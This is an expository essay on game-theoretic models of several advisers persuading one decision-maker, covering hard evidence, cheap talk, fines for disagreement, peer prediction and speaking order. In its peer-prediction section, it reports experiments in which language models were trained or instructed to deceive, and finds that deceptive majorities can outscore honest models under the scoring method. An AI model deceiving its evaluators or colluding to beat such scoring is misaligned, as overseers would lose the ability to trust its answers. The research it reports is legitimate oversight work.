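The paper's example is abstract, but it could describe a minister deciding where to build a flood wall and which of two finishes to give it. The right place is worth 1 to her and the right finish 0.01. She can also choose a compromise finish, which is always worth two thirds as much as the right one. Her advisers all want the compromise finish in the right place. A lone adviser would tell her the place but leave her unsure about the finish, so she would choose the compromise and get about 1.007. With two advisers, there is an equilibrium in which both reveal only the right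 finish. She then never chooses the compromise, so neither adviser gains by telling her the place, and neither can take back what the other has revealed. She chooses the right finish but has only an even chance of choosing the right place, so she gets 0.51 on average.

Having two advisers also makes full revelation an equilibrium when both can run the same tests and settle the question completely, even if both would dislike that outcome. If one reveals everything, the other can't change the outcome, so he may as well do the same. This isn't very reassuring, because both advisers would prefer a less informative equilibrium if one exists. Gentzkow and Kamenica therefore look at the least informative equilibria. They find that if the condition holds and all advisers can run the same tests, neither adding advisers nor making their aims less alike can make these equilibria less informative.

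A panel of opponents is safer because it can rule out the less informative equilibria. Every equilibrium is as informative as the tests allow if the advisers' interests are strictly zero-sum, they share the same tests, and the condition holds.

### Opponents who test independently

In the courtroom example, each lawyer could aim a test at exactly the people the other's test had left in doubt. Real advisers often can't do this. When two lobbyists commission separate reports on a chemical, for example, neither knows what the other's report will find. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2022) study advisers with directly opposed aims whose tests are independent once the state is fixed. They find that full revelation is still typically the only equilibrium.

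An adviser can no longer adjust his test to each of his rival's results, so the argument instead gives him a test strong enough to outweigh any result short of proof. Suppose the defence lawyer orders a test that sometimes leaves doubt, and its strongest evidence of innocence, short of proof, is a result ten times as likely for an innocent person as for a guilty one. The prosecutor can reply with a test that flags all 30 guilty people and 3 of the 70 innocent. A flagged person is ten times as likely to be guilty as innocent, so even after the defence's best inconclusive result the chance of guilt is 0.5, and the judge convicts. The prosecutor therefore gets all 30 guilty people convicted, plus any of the 3 flagged innocent people whom the defence's test doesn't clear outright. On average that is more than 30 convictions, and the defence lawyer could have held him to 30 by revealing everything,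 so the defence lawyer leaves no doubt in any equilibrium.

In Ravindran and Cui's model, the decision-maker learns the true state in every equilibrium if and only if the advisers' payoffs are "globally nonlinear". This means that for every pair of states, at least one adviser's payoff is not a straight line when plotted against the decision-maker's belief as it moves from certainty about one state to certainty about the other. An adviser whose plot is a straight line expects to do equally well whether she finds out which of the two states is true or stays unsure. With only two states, the condition is therefore that at least one adviser cares what she learns.

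If the decision-maker chooses from a finite list of actions, the condition is almost always equivalent to each state having its own best action. That can't be true if there are more states than actions, since at least two states must then share a best action. Suppose the threat from climate change is low, medium or high, and a politician can pass no law, a weak one or a strong one. An oil lobbyist always wants the weakest option and an environmental lobbyist always wants the strongest. If the politician would choose a weak law for a medium threat, she learns the state exactly. If she would choose the strong law for both medium and high threats, neither lobbyist cares whether she can tell those two apart, and in some equilibria she can't.

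But she never confuses a medium or high threat with a low one. Ravindran and Cui prove that she always learns enough to take the action she would have taken with full information. Someone else who relies on the same reports may need to know more. An engineer, for example, needs to know whether the threat is medium or high before designing a sea wall.

Full information can also hurt a group that decides by vote. In another of their examples, two politicians compete for three voters, one of whom always prefers the first politician. Each of the other two slightly prefers the first politician in one state and strongly prefers the second in the other, but the states are reversed between them. If nobody learns the state, both vote for the second politician, who wins. If everybody learns it, one of them always votes for the first politician, who then wins with two votes. Two of the three voters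 would prefer that nobody learn the state, but the competing politicians reveal it in every equilibrium.

Advisers whose aims are nearly, but not directly, opposed still reveal nearly everything. These results don't hold, however, when advisers are severely limited in what they can test. Ravindran and Cui construct a case in which each adviser has one fairly strong test and one very weak one, and gains only if the decision-maker's belief lands on exactly the right number. Alone, either adviser would run his strong test and move her belief from 0.5 to roughly 0.25 or 0.75. Together, both run their weak tests, because a small shift in her belief is enough to make the other's strong test miss the right number. Her belief then stays between about 0.47 and 0.53. Few real advisers have payoffs that sensitive, but the example shows that opposed aims aren't enough by themselves. Simple tests are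 usually enough if each adviser can repeat one imperfect test, such as a trial on a single subject, as many times as he likes, so that his evidence can approach conclusive proof.

Independent tests can help even when the advisers all want the same action. The lone prosecutor did not benefit the judge, but *Non-Competing Persuaders* (Wu, 2017) shows that when two or more advisers who want the same action run independent tests, there are always equilibria in which the decision-maker gains.

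### How an extra adviser can lose information

In *On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders*, Li and Norman (2018) examined the claim that adding an adviser can't reduce the information revealed. The claim relies on three assumptions: advisers can correlate their tests in any way they like, they all move at once, and they don't randomize. Li and Norman constructed examples showing that if any one of these fails, an extra adviser can reduce the information revealed.

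An example from Gentzkow and Kamenica shows how this can happen with independent tests. Each adviser decides how many trials to run, and only the total matters. Ann's first choice is no trials, and her second is exactly two. Bob's first choice is one trial, and his second is also two. If the total were zero, Bob would add a trial. If it were one, Ann would add another. If it were two and Bob had run any of them, he would drop one. If Ann had run both, she would drop both. So any equilibrium has at least three trials.

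Suppose Carol, a neutral adviser who doesn't care about the total, joins Ann and Bob and happens to run two trials. Ann and Bob can't cancel hers, and neither wants a third trial, so they run none. Adding Carol leaves the decision-maker less informed, because she gets two trials instead of the three or more that Ann and Bob would have run when competing with each other.

Randomizing causes trouble for the earlier proof, which relies on an adviser adding exactly the right amount. If his rival tosses a coin to decide between running one trial and none, an adviser who wants a total of two can't be sure of getting it. The order of moves matters because an adviser may keep quiet if he expects his disclosure to provoke a worse one from someone who speaks later. Li and Norman (2021), in *Sequential persuasion*, found that taking turns never produces a more informative equilibrium than moving simultaneously.

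### Advisers who each know a different part

Sometimes no adviser can investigate a rival's claims, because each knows only his own part of the state. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) studies two sellers, each with a product that is either good or bad. Each seller knows only his own product's quality and commits to a rule for reporting it. The buyer can buy one product or neither. She gains 1 from a good product and loses 1 from a bad one, while each seller just wants to make the sale.

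If the buyer simply does what is best for her after hearing the reports, honesty can be an equilibrium only when the products tend to be good together. Let *x* be the chance that both are good, *y* the chance that only the first is, and *z* the chance that only the second is. When both are certainly good, she picks the first with probability *p*. Honesty is an equilibrium if and only if

*px* ≥ *y* and (1 − *p*)*x* ≥ *z*

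Some value of *p* satisfies both conditions exactly when *x* ≥ *y* + *z*, that is, when the probability that both products are good is at least as high as the probability that only one is.

This is because exaggeration loses a seller sales when his rival's product is good and wins him sales when it is bad. Suppose all four combinations are equally likely and *p* is ½. An honest first seller makes a sale 37.5% of the time. If he always calls his product good, the buyer chooses the second product whenever its seller truthfully reports that it is good. When the second seller reports a bad product, she buys the first because it has a 50% chance of being good, so the first seller makes a sale 50% of the time overall. But if the chance that both products are good is 0.49 and each has a 0.15 chance of being the only good one, an honest first seller makes a sale 39.5% of the time, and no exaggeration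 does better.

Teja and colleagues show that the buyer can fix this for any prior if she commits to a rule before the sellers choose how to report. For example, she can buy from the first seller with a probability equal to her belief that only his product is good plus *p* times her belief that both products are good. She uses the matching formula for the second seller and otherwise buys nothing. In the case with four equally likely combinations, a seller who always claims to be good now makes a sale 37.5% of the time, as often as an honest one. The buyer's beliefs must average out to the prior, so no way of reporting can raise a seller's expected sales. It is then an equilibrium for both sellers to be honest, and this gives the buyer the highest possible payoff. A similar rule works for any number of sellers.

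But under that rule, a seller does equally well whatever he reports, so it is also an equilibrium for the sellers to say nothing useful. The buyer could give each seller a reason to match an honest rival by refusing to buy anything unless both had fully revealed their quality, which also meets Teja and colleagues' conditions. Under either rule, she has to keep her word even when she is 90% sure that a product is good and so wants to buy it. If the sellers expect her to give in, they'll go back to exaggerating.

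## Comparing claims that cannot be checked, and punishing disagreement

When the minister had only one engineer and could not check the engineer's claims, she could learn only which of four rough ranges contained the right figure for her flood wall. If a second engineer also knows the figure, she can sometimes learn it exactly by comparing their reports.

### Believing the lower figure

Suppose both engineers want her to spend too much, and they report at the same time. She spends the lower of the two figures. Say the right figure is 0.5 and the first engineer reports it. If the second says 0.6, she still spends 0.5. If he says 0.4, she spends 0.4, which he likes even less. Neither engineer can do better than tell the truth if the other does, so honesty is an equilibrium.

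The size of the biases doesn't matter. An engineer whose preferred figure was too high by a quarter of the budget was useless on his own, but two such engineers can give her the exact figure. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, trace the rule to a remark by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, whose paper is mainly about advisers who speak in turn.

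The engineers can get around the rule if they talk to each other first. Suppose one has a bias of 1/40, the other has a bias of 1/4, and they agree to say 0.525. She then spends 0.525, and neither engineer wants to back out. They can't get her to spend more, because the milder engineer would undercut any higher figure. A deal between them therefore raises her spending by no more than the smaller of their biases, which is a good reason to have at least one mild adviser on the panel.

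### When the advisers pull in opposite directions

Suppose the second adviser is instead a treasury official who wants her to spend 1/40 too little. He would exploit the lower-report rule, so she needs a response to disagreement that neither adviser can gain from.

Suppose the engineer says 0.51 and the official says 0.50. If the truth is 0.50, the engineer has lied, and he gains if she spends anything between 0.50 and 0.55. If the truth is 0.51, the official has lied, and he gains if she spends anything between 0.46 and 0.51. She doesn't know which of them lied, so she has to make both lies unprofitable by spending 0.46 or less, or 0.55 or more. Either choice misses both reported figures by at least 0.04, although they differ by only 0.01.

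Larger biases require harsher responses. If each adviser's bias is 1/4, she must respond to the same disagreement by spending either at most 0.01 or the whole budget. If the two biases add up to more than half the range, some disagreements leave her no option that would deter both possible liars, and full revelation is impossible. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, extend this to decisions of any shape. Full revelation is possible exactly when every disagreement leaves her some option that neither possible liar would gain from.

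It is hard to believe she would carry out such a threat. With cheap talk she can't commit to a response, so she would spend almost nothing after hearing 0.50 and 0.51 only if she believed the river needs almost no wall. Honest advisers who know the truth never disagree, so she never expected a disagreement, and the usual definition of equilibrium lets her conclude anything from an event she didn't expect.

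### Asking each adviser about something else

Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, found that a decision maker can often avoid such threats if the decision has more than one part. For example, a minister must choose how much to spend on the north bank and how much on the south. The northern contractor wants 0.1 too much for the north but agrees with her about the south, while the southern contractor wants 0.1 too much for the south but agrees with her about the north. She asks the northern contractor what the south needs and the southern contractor what the north needs. Each can change only the part of the decision on which he agrees with her, so each tells the truth, however large his bias about his own bank.

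The contractors answer different questions, so their reports can't contradict each other and she never has to interpret a contradiction. A small honest mistake leads only to a small mistake in spending.

A deal between the contractors is also hard to keep. Suppose each contractor's loss is the sum of his squared errors. Each has a loss of 0.01 when both are honest, and 0.005 when each overstates the other's needs by 0.05. But a contractor who breaks the deal by telling the truth about the other bank cuts his loss to 0.0025, so both have a reason to cheat.

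The advisers' biases don't have to concern separate parts of the decision. Suppose an engineer who wants equally too much for both banks replaces the southern contractor. He agrees with her about how to split a fixed total, so she asks him what the north needs and offsets any change in that figure with an opposite change to the south's share. She asks the northern contractor for the total. Because the engineer's answer sets the north's share, changing the total changes only the south's share, on which the contractor agrees with her. This works for any two biases that don't point in the same or exactly opposite directions, but she has to know both directions.

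She also has to be able to act on both answers together. Ambrus and Takahashi give the example of a policymaker who divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants to spend too much on education, and a right-wing analyst too much on the military. Battaglini's method has her ask the right-wing analyst about education and the left-wing analyst about the military, then give the rest to healthcare. But if one says that education needs 60% and the other that the military needs 50%, she can't do both. The analysts can therefore disagree again, and she needs a way to respond when they do.

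If the analysts disagree, the decision maker can punish both by giving the whole budget to healthcare. One analyst cares about little except education and the other about little except the military, so no budget is worse for either. Ambrus and Takahashi proved that full revelation can survive arbitrarily large biases only if both advisers have the same least favourite option, as they do here.

Meyer and colleagues allow for very large biases in their model. They show that whenever full revelation is possible, the decision-maker can also achieve it with small punishments for small disagreements. In the budget example, she would ask both analysts for both figures, believe the lower figure for education and the lower one for the military, and give the rest to healthcare.

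If the advisers want exactly opposite things, no option is the worst for both, and when their biases are large, they won't reveal everything they know. Opponents were the safest choice when advisers had hard evidence, but if claims can't be checked, two advisers who lean the same way can reveal more, provided they don't collude.

### When honest advisers make mistakes

If each engineer occasionally gets the figure completely wrong, honest reports will sometimes differ, and the minister can no longer choose freely what to believe when they do. Suppose the two engineers both want more, the truth is 0.5, and the first reports 0.5 while the second reports 0.55. The minister concludes that one of them is wrong but can't tell which, so she spends about 0.525. An engineer with a bias of 1/40 wants exactly that amount, so the lower-report rule fails. Battaglini also proved that no equilibrium is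 fully revealing when opposed advisers make errors of this kind about a single number.

She can still get close to the truth if the range is wide compared with the biases. Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, do this by splitting one question into two artificial ones. For example, she could divide her budget range into nine equal bands and label them, from lowest to highest:

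11, 22, 33, 12, 23, 31, 13, 21, 32

One engineer reports the first digit of the right band and the other reports the second. Suppose the right band is the fifth, 23. The first engineer could move her to band 13 or 33, each two bands away, by saying 1 or 3 instead of 2. The second engineer could only move her three bands away. With a bias of 1/40, neither wants to move her nearly that far in either direction. If they make no mistakes, her average squared error is about 0.001, compared with 0.0083 with one engineer.

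Every pair of digits corresponds to a real band, so she never has to believe anything implausible. Because lying leaves each engineer clearly worse off, a small chance that his colleague has made a mistake doesn't make it worthwhile.

The scheme breaks down if the engineers' estimates are always slightly off, because an engineer whose estimate is near the edge of a band can't be sure which band his colleague has in mind. Ambrus and Lu solve this problem with an impartial mediator or, under stricter conditions, a second round of talk. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, set a more demanding requirement, that equilibria survive a broad class of beliefs about the advisers' errors. No equilibrium that meets it is fully revealing, however wide the range, and it is best to consult advisers with small and opposite biases.

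### Fining advisers who disagree

So far the minister could punish advisers only through her decision about the wall. A contract lets her fine them instead. Suppose two inspectors each examine a dam that is as likely to be sound as cracked. Each is right 95% of the time, independently of the other. Honest reports disagree when exactly one inspector is wrong, which happens 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of the time. If one inspector reports the opposite of what he found and the other is honest, the reports disagree 90.5% of the time.

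Now suppose the minister fines each inspector an amount *P* whenever they disagree, which doesn't require finding out who lied. Lying raises an inspector's expected fine by (0.905 − 0.095)*P*, or 0.81*P*, so the fine deters any gain *g* smaller than 0.81*P*. To deter a bribe of £10,000, *P* has to be more than about £12,350.

Honest inspectors lose 0.095*P* on average, about £1,170 here. She can return this as a flat fee, so that an honest inspector breaks even and a lone liar is still 0.81*P* worse off. In the 1980s, Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean applied a similar idea to auctions. When bidders' valuations are correlated, each bidder can partly predict the others' reports from his own valuation. The seller can make him take a side bet on those reports that breaks even on average if he is honest and loses heavily if he isn't. With large enough bets, she can learn every valuation and leave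 the bidders no profit, as long as they don't mind risk and can pay when they lose.

The bets have to be large when each adviser knows little. The fines needed to deter each £1 of gain rise quickly as the inspectors become less accurate:

| Each inspector is right | Honest inspectors disagree | A lone liar disagrees | Fine needed | Average cost to an honest inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5% | 90.5% | £1.23 | £0.12 |
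| 75% | 37.5% | 62.5% | £4 | £1.50 |
| 60% | 48% | 52% | £25 | £12 |

Adding a third inspector makes the fines fairer because it lets her fine only the inspector who disagrees with the other two. If each inspector is 95% accurate, she fines a given inspector 4.75% of the time when all three are honest, and a lone liar 85.75% of the time. The difference is still 81 percentage points, so the fine deters lying as much as before, but honest inspectors pay half as much on average.

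Sometimes a fourth adviser removes the need for fines. A chapter of Larionov's *Essays in Mechanism Design* (2022), written with Hien Pham, Takuro Yamashita and Shuguang Zhu, considers advisers whose information is useless on its own, although any two honest reports together reveal the state. If one of four advisers lies, every pair of the other three reports points to the same state, so the decision-maker can identify the liar and ignore him. With three advisers, only one honest pair is left and she can't tell which it is, but she can see that the reports are inconsistent and fine everyone.

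### Rewarding reports that predict other reports

Fining disagreement works badly when one answer is much more likely than the other. Suppose 99 dams in 100 are sound, and an inspector's tests indicate a crack. The dam is still probably sound, and there is about an 80% chance that his colleague will say so. His best chance of avoiding a fine is to say the same, so the fine would suppress the warnings that the minister most needs.

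*Peer prediction* corrects for this by rewarding a report for how much it improves a forecast of someone else's report. In one version, an adviser's score is

log Pr(colleague's report, given his) − log Pr(colleague's report)

With natural logarithms, each of these inspectors scores 1.20 if both report a crack, only 0.01 if both give the obvious answer that there is none, and −0.16 if their reports differ. An inspector who has found a crack expects to score 0.11 if he reports it and −0.02 if he hides it.

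Qiu, Carroll and Allen (*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, 2026) used this score to train and evaluate language models without giving the scoring system any correct answers. A separate model estimates how much one model's answer helps to predict another's. In one experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate, and then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy, although the model that computed the scores had only 135 million parameters. Training on direct grades from that small model, or from one with 7 billion parameters, worked less well.

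Qiu and colleagues found that direct graders did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100-fold. They suggest that a weak model can't answer a hard question itself, so its forecast relies heavily on the other model's answer. A misleading answer then hurts the forecast more, so it gets a lower score.

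The scores are still a rough guide. When Qiu and colleagues compared an honest copy of a model with a copy told to deceive, the honest one scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. Average scores tracked accuracy well in mathematics (a correlation of 0.80) but not in the humanities (0.02), and in general knowledge the correlation was negative (−0.56).

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a different formula to stop models from earning rewards by simply agreeing. Several models judge whether another model's answers are correct. For each pair of judges, *a* is the number of times both say "correct", *d* is the number of times both say "incorrect", and *b* and *c* are the numbers of disagreements in each direction. The formula calculates *ad* − *bc* separately for two halves of a batch of questions,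 then multiplies the two results.

Suppose *a* and *d* are 4 and *b* and *c* are 1 in each half. Then *ad* − *bc* is 15 in each half, and the reward is 15 × 15 = 225. If one judge says "correct" every time, *ad* − *bc* is zero and so is the reward. But if a judge reverses every verdict, both factors become −15 and the reward is still 225, because a consistent liar's reports carry as much information as an honest judge's. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the judges start close to honest and don't change much. They report accuracy gains of more than 10% over existing methods, but they tested how well the method corrects errors, not whether it catches models that are trying to deceive.

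### Two advisers telling the same lie

If both dam inspectors report the opposite of what they find, they disagree 9.5% of the time, just as honest inspectors do, so they collect their bribes and pay no more in fines. If one of them tells the truth instead, he'll disagree with his colleague 90.5% of the time, so the fine now discourages him from being honest.

The fine can even create a reason to collude. Two inspectors with no bribe to collect could agree to call every dam sound. They would never disagree, so each would save 0.095*P*.

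The theorems of Qiu and colleagues also cover only lone deceivers, so they don't rule out a deceptive majority outscoring honest advisers. Qiu and colleagues ran tests with four copies of a model, some of which they told to deceive. With one scoring model, the deceivers scored higher than the honest copies when they made up at least half the group. With a much smaller scoring model, the honest copies still scored higher when the group was evenly split, and the results were mixed when three of the four were deceivers.

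Choosing advisers who want opposite lies makes a shared lie harder to agree on, but large fines for honest mistakes give even opponents something to gain from a deal. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer, for example, won't agree to say "guilty" every time. But if guilt and innocence are equally likely, they could toss a coin in private and both report the result. Each would win half the cases, the same as if both told the truth, and neither would ever pay a fine.

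Checking some of the answers is more reliable, if the truth can be established. Suppose the minister drains one dam in twenty to check the reports and fines any inspector whose report was wrong. An inspector who reports the opposite of what he finds is wrong 95% of the time, compared with 5% for an honest one, so the fine must be about 22 times the gain from lying to deter him. That is a large fine, but it works even if his colleague is lying too.

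She could also design her threats with joint lies in mind. Larionov does this for a seller who holds repeated auctions and suspects the bidders of colluding. He works out the bidders' most profitable joint deviation and sets future minimum prices that make it unprofitable. If the bidders are patient enough, the seller can get nearly all the profit, although Larionov considers only schemes in which every bidder follows the same strategy. The method is harder to apply to advice because a seller can see when a bidder stays away from an auction, but someone taking advice can't tell from two matching reports whether both advisers are lying.

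Even against a lone liar, a fine works only if the inspectors expect to pay it when they disagree. The minister can collect a fine without holding strange beliefs about dams, which she needed when her only punishment was a bad decision. But if the fine works, both inspectors are honest, and every disagreement she punishes is an honest mistake. She will be tempted to let them off, and if they expect her to, the fine won't deter them from lying. She would do better to set the fine in a contract that doesn't let her waive it.

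## Deciding who speaks first and who may reply

A minister who can't fine her advisers can still decide when they speak. The advisers in the last two sections mostly reported at the same time, but in a trial or a cabinet meeting each speaker has heard the one before, and sometimes the opening speaker gets to answer. With cheap talk, having advisers speak in turn can prevent the minister from learning the exact figure that she could get from separate reports, and a right of reply can let her learn it after all. With committed experiments, extra replies add almost nothing, but who speaks last matters a great deal.

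### Why nobody corrects a small exaggeration

When two engineers both want too large a flood wall and report separately, the minister can get the exact figure by believing the lower report. Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, prove that if two perfectly informed advisers instead speak publicly, once each and in turn, no equilibrium fully reveals what they know.

To see why, suppose there were such an equilibrium and the right figure is 0.50. Once the first engineer has spoken, his colleague's reply in effect picks the minister's spending from a list of amounts. If the first engineer says what he would say if the right figure were 0.51, the list must contain 0.51 and nothing slightly higher, because otherwise the colleague would pick the higher amount when 0.51 was right. So if the first engineer says the same thing when the right figure is 0.50, his colleague still picks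 0.51, which is closer to what the colleague wants than anything lower on the list. The first engineer gains by exaggerating, so this isn't an equilibrium.

If they had reported separately, the colleague would have said 0.50 without knowing about the exaggeration. Here he hears the exaggeration before he speaks, and he likes it.

### Two advisers who lean the same way

Krishna and Morgan also show that when both advisers lean the same way and speak in turn, the minister does no better than with the less biased one alone. In their example, a mild engineer with a bias of 1/40 speaks first and a keen one with a bias of 1/9 speaks second. In one equilibrium, the minister learns which of four intervals contains the right figure, with breaks at 1/180, 22/180 and 61/180. The intervals are about 0.006, 0.117, 0.217 and 0.661 wide, so her expected loss is

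(0.006³ + 0.117³ + 0.217³ + 0.661³) / 12 ≈ 0.025

The mild engineer alone could have held her loss to 0.0083, a third as much. The keen engineer alone would have left her with a loss of 0.033.

The keen engineer adds the break at 1/180, but this barely helps the minister. If the mild engineer reports the lowest interval, the keen one can either let her spend 1/360 or push her up to 83/360, and he prefers the larger amount once the truth passes 1/180. The mild engineer doesn't want her to spend that much, so above 1/180 he reports the next interval, for which she spends 23/360.

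They can't do better because a break holds only if at least one engineer would refuse to exaggerate across it. If both prefer the larger amount when the truth is just below a break, the mild engineer exaggerates and the keen one doesn't correct him. Each interval must therefore be wider than the one below it by at least 0.1, which is four times the smaller bias. With the mild engineer alone, each increase in width must be exactly 0.1, whereas here the increases are 0.111, 0.1 and 0.444.

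Before he learns the figure, the keen engineer would also prefer that the minister hear only his colleague. His expected loss is hers plus a constant, so the arrangement that is best for her on average is also best for him.

### An opponent who can object

Suppose a treasury official who wants to spend 1/40 too little can now reply to the engineer. After the engineer names a figure, the official can accept it or name another that is lower by at least 1/20, which is twice his bias. The minister spends the figure the official accepts or names.

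If the engineer truthfully says 0.50, the official would like 0.475 but can only choose 0.50 or a figure of 0.45 or less. He finds 0.50 as good as 0.45, so he accepts 0.50. If the engineer says 0.52 instead, the official can and does bring the figure down to 0.47, which is worse for the engineer than the result of telling the truth.

This fails only near the bottom of the range. If the engineer says 0.04 when the truth is 0.03, the official can't subtract 0.05. For such small walls, the engineer says only that the figure is below 0.05, and the minister spends 0.025. Her expected loss is about 0.00001, compared with 0.0083 if an engineer with the same bias advised her alone.

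Krishna and Morgan prove that consulting two opposed advisers is always better than consulting one, unless both are extremists, in which case they reveal nothing. Advisers who would be useless alone can together reveal part of the range exactly. In the scheme above, the part that stays vague is twice as wide as the bias of the adviser who replies, so an official with a bias of 1/4 would leave everything below 0.5 vague, and one with a bias of 1/2 would leave the whole range vague. A large bias in the engineer who speaks first does not widen the vague part. This fits Krishna and Morgan's finding that the benefit disappears when an extremist speaks last.

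The minister has to believe the official's lower figure, although she knows he wants to spend too little. As with the punishments in the previous section, equilibrium permits this because he never objects. But it is more plausible than some of those punishments, since she only has to side with one of her advisers.

### Giving the engineer a rebuttal

In the published 2001 version of their paper, Krishna and Morgan add that a right of rebuttal can bring about full revelation when biases are opposed. One way to do this is to ensure that whoever objects always has room to move the figure. The engineer first says which half of the range the figure is in.

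- If he says the upper half, he names the figure. The official can accept it or name one that is lower by at least twice his own bias.
- If he says the lower half, the official names the figure. The engineer can accept it or name one that is higher by at least twice *his* own bias.

Suppose each adviser has a bias of 1/4, so that neither would be any use alone, and the truth is 0.30. The engineer says "lower half" and the official says 0.30. The engineer would like 0.55, but his only alternative is 0.80 or higher, which is no better for him, so he accepts 0.30. If the official had tried 0.20, the engineer would have raised it to 0.70. If the engineer had said "upper half" and named 0.60, the official would have cut it to 0.05.

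The engineer also can't gain by saying "lower half" when the truth is 0.70, because the official would then name a figure just over 0.50 and the engineer would have no room to raise it. So both tell the truth and the minister learns the exact figure. If she moves the dividing line to suit the two biases, the scheme works whenever the biases add up to no more than half the range, which is also the limit for opposed advisers who report at the same time.

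### Tests that nobody can take back

When the prosecutor and the defence lawyer ordered tests at the same time, the judge learned the truth. In *Sequential Bayesian Persuasion*, Wu (2018) has the prosecutor order tests first, and the defence lawyer sees the results before ordering any of his own.

Suppose the prosecutor's test clears 60 of the 70 innocent defendants and leaves the other 10 mixed with the 30 guilty. The judge would convict all 40, but the defence lawyer then proves that 21 of them are guilty. That leaves 9 guilty and 10 innocent defendants, and the judge acquits all 19. The prosecutor gets 21 convictions instead of the 30 he would have got by revealing everything. He loses convictions in the same way if he leaves any other doubt, so he reveals everything at the start and the defence lawyer orders no tests.

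Wu calls this a *silent equilibrium*, because at most one adviser reveals anything. Wu proves that one always exists in games of this kind, and Li and Norman prove it independently. The defence lawyer's presence saved 30 innocent people from conviction, even though the court record shows no contribution from him.

Wu also shows that two directly opposed advisers who speak in turn can always sustain full revelation. Other pairs may be unable to sustain it when they speak in turn, even though full revelation is always an equilibrium when both advisers can run every test and they speak simultaneously.

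### Working back from the last speaker

Li and Norman solve these games backwards, starting with the beliefs that the last adviser would leave alone. From that list they remove any belief that the adviser before him would rather split into others on the list, and so on back to the opening speaker. The remaining beliefs are *stable*, meaning that nobody wants to add to them, given what later speakers would do. The opening speaker picks the mixture of stable beliefs he likes best among those that average to the prior.

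Adding an adviser who speaks first can't make the outcome less informative, because he can only remove beliefs from the list. Adding one who speaks last can make it less informative, because he changes where the list starts.

In one of their examples, there are two possible states. Say that a dam is either cracked or sound, and the minister's prior that it is cracked is 0.8. She has one adviser and is thinking of adding another:

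| Who speaks | Her possible beliefs afterwards | Chance that she ends up certain |
|---|---|---|
| Old adviser alone | 0.5 or 1 | 60% |
| Old adviser, then newcomer | 0.67 or 1 | 40% |
| Newcomer, then old adviser | 0 or 1 | 100% |

The old adviser would like to leave her belief at 0.5 when he doesn't prove that there is a crack. If the newcomer speaks last, he will split that belief into 0 and 0.67, which the old adviser dislikes. To avoid this, the old adviser proves fewer cracks, which leaves her belief at 0.67, where the newcomer is content. If the old adviser speaks last, he will split any uncertain belief the newcomer leaves in the way that is worst for the newcomer, so the newcomer leaves her in no doubt.

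With only two possible states, adding an adviser who speaks before the others always leaves the decision maker at least as well informed. With more states, the new outcome can't be less informative than the old one, but the two may be impossible to rank.

The same reasoning explains why taking turns is never more informative than moving at once. When advisers move at once, a belief survives only if none of them would gain by adding any test, but when they take turns, it has to withstand only the tests whose results later speakers would leave alone. This assumes, as in the section on investigation, that advisers can correlate their tests freely and don't randomize. When either assumption fails, Li and Norman find cases where taking turns is more informative.

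No position in the speaking order is best for every adviser. The last speaker can respond to everything the others have disclosed, while the first sets a minimum level of disclosure that nobody can undo. In Wu's examples, the same adviser prefers to go last against one opponent and first against another.

### What an extra turn is worth

Rebuttals are nearly useless in Li and Norman's model. Only each adviser's last turn counts, because he can reveal then anything he could have revealed earlier. If three advisers speak in the order 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, for example, the stable beliefs are the same as for the order 1, 3, 2.

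The exception is an extra turn at the very beginning, because the opener chooses among the stable beliefs. Li and Norman give a numerical case with three equally likely states. Suppose one of three firms, A, B or C, caused a spill. The stable beliefs are certainty about any one firm, an even split between A and B, and an even split between B and C. The two advisers' payoffs are:

| The decision-maker ends up | Adviser 1 | Adviser 2 |
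|---|---|---|
| Sure it was A | 0 | −1 |
| Sure it was B | −1 | −1 |
| Sure it was C | −1 | 0 |
| Torn between A and B | 0 | 1 |
| Torn between B and C | 1 | 0 |

If adviser 1 speaks first, he reveals only whether it was A. A third of the time the decision-maker learns that it was A, and otherwise she can't tell whether it was B or C. Adviser 1's expected payoff is 2/3 and adviser 2's is −1/3. If adviser 2 speaks first, he reveals only whether it was C, and the payoffs are reversed. Neither outcome is more informative, but a decision-maker about to sign a contract with A would want adviser 1 to speak first.

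Rebuttal mattered with cheap talk because the engineer's figure was believable only if someone could object to it. The right to object has to move from one adviser to the other, depending on who has room to push the decision his way, and that takes another turn. A test result doesn't need this support because it means the same thing whoever speaks next, and an adviser can present as much evidence as he likes in one turn. Li and Norman suggest that repeated rebuttals in real courts must therefore exist for reasons their model leaves out, such as private information or limits on how much one argument can carry.

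### When there is time for only two arguments

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) study that second reason by looking for the debate rules that give a listener with limited time the best chance of reaching the right conclusion. A human judge of a debate between AI systems has much the same problem.

Their example works like this. Five considerations bear on whether to build a flood wall, and each is equally likely to favour building or not. The right decision follows the majority. A contractor who wants the wall and an official who doesn't both know all five, and each can prove any consideration that is on his side. The minister has time for two arguments. There are 32 possible combinations, all equally likely, and the best rules of each kind get the following number wrong:

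| Form of debate | Wrong decisions out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Contractor alone gives two arguments | 4 |
| Each gives one argument, at the same time | 5 |
| Contractor gives one argument, then the official replies with one | 3 |

So here taking turns beats speaking at once. To get down to three mistakes, the minister has to announce in advance which replies will count:

| If the contractor proves | The official wins only by proving |
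|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

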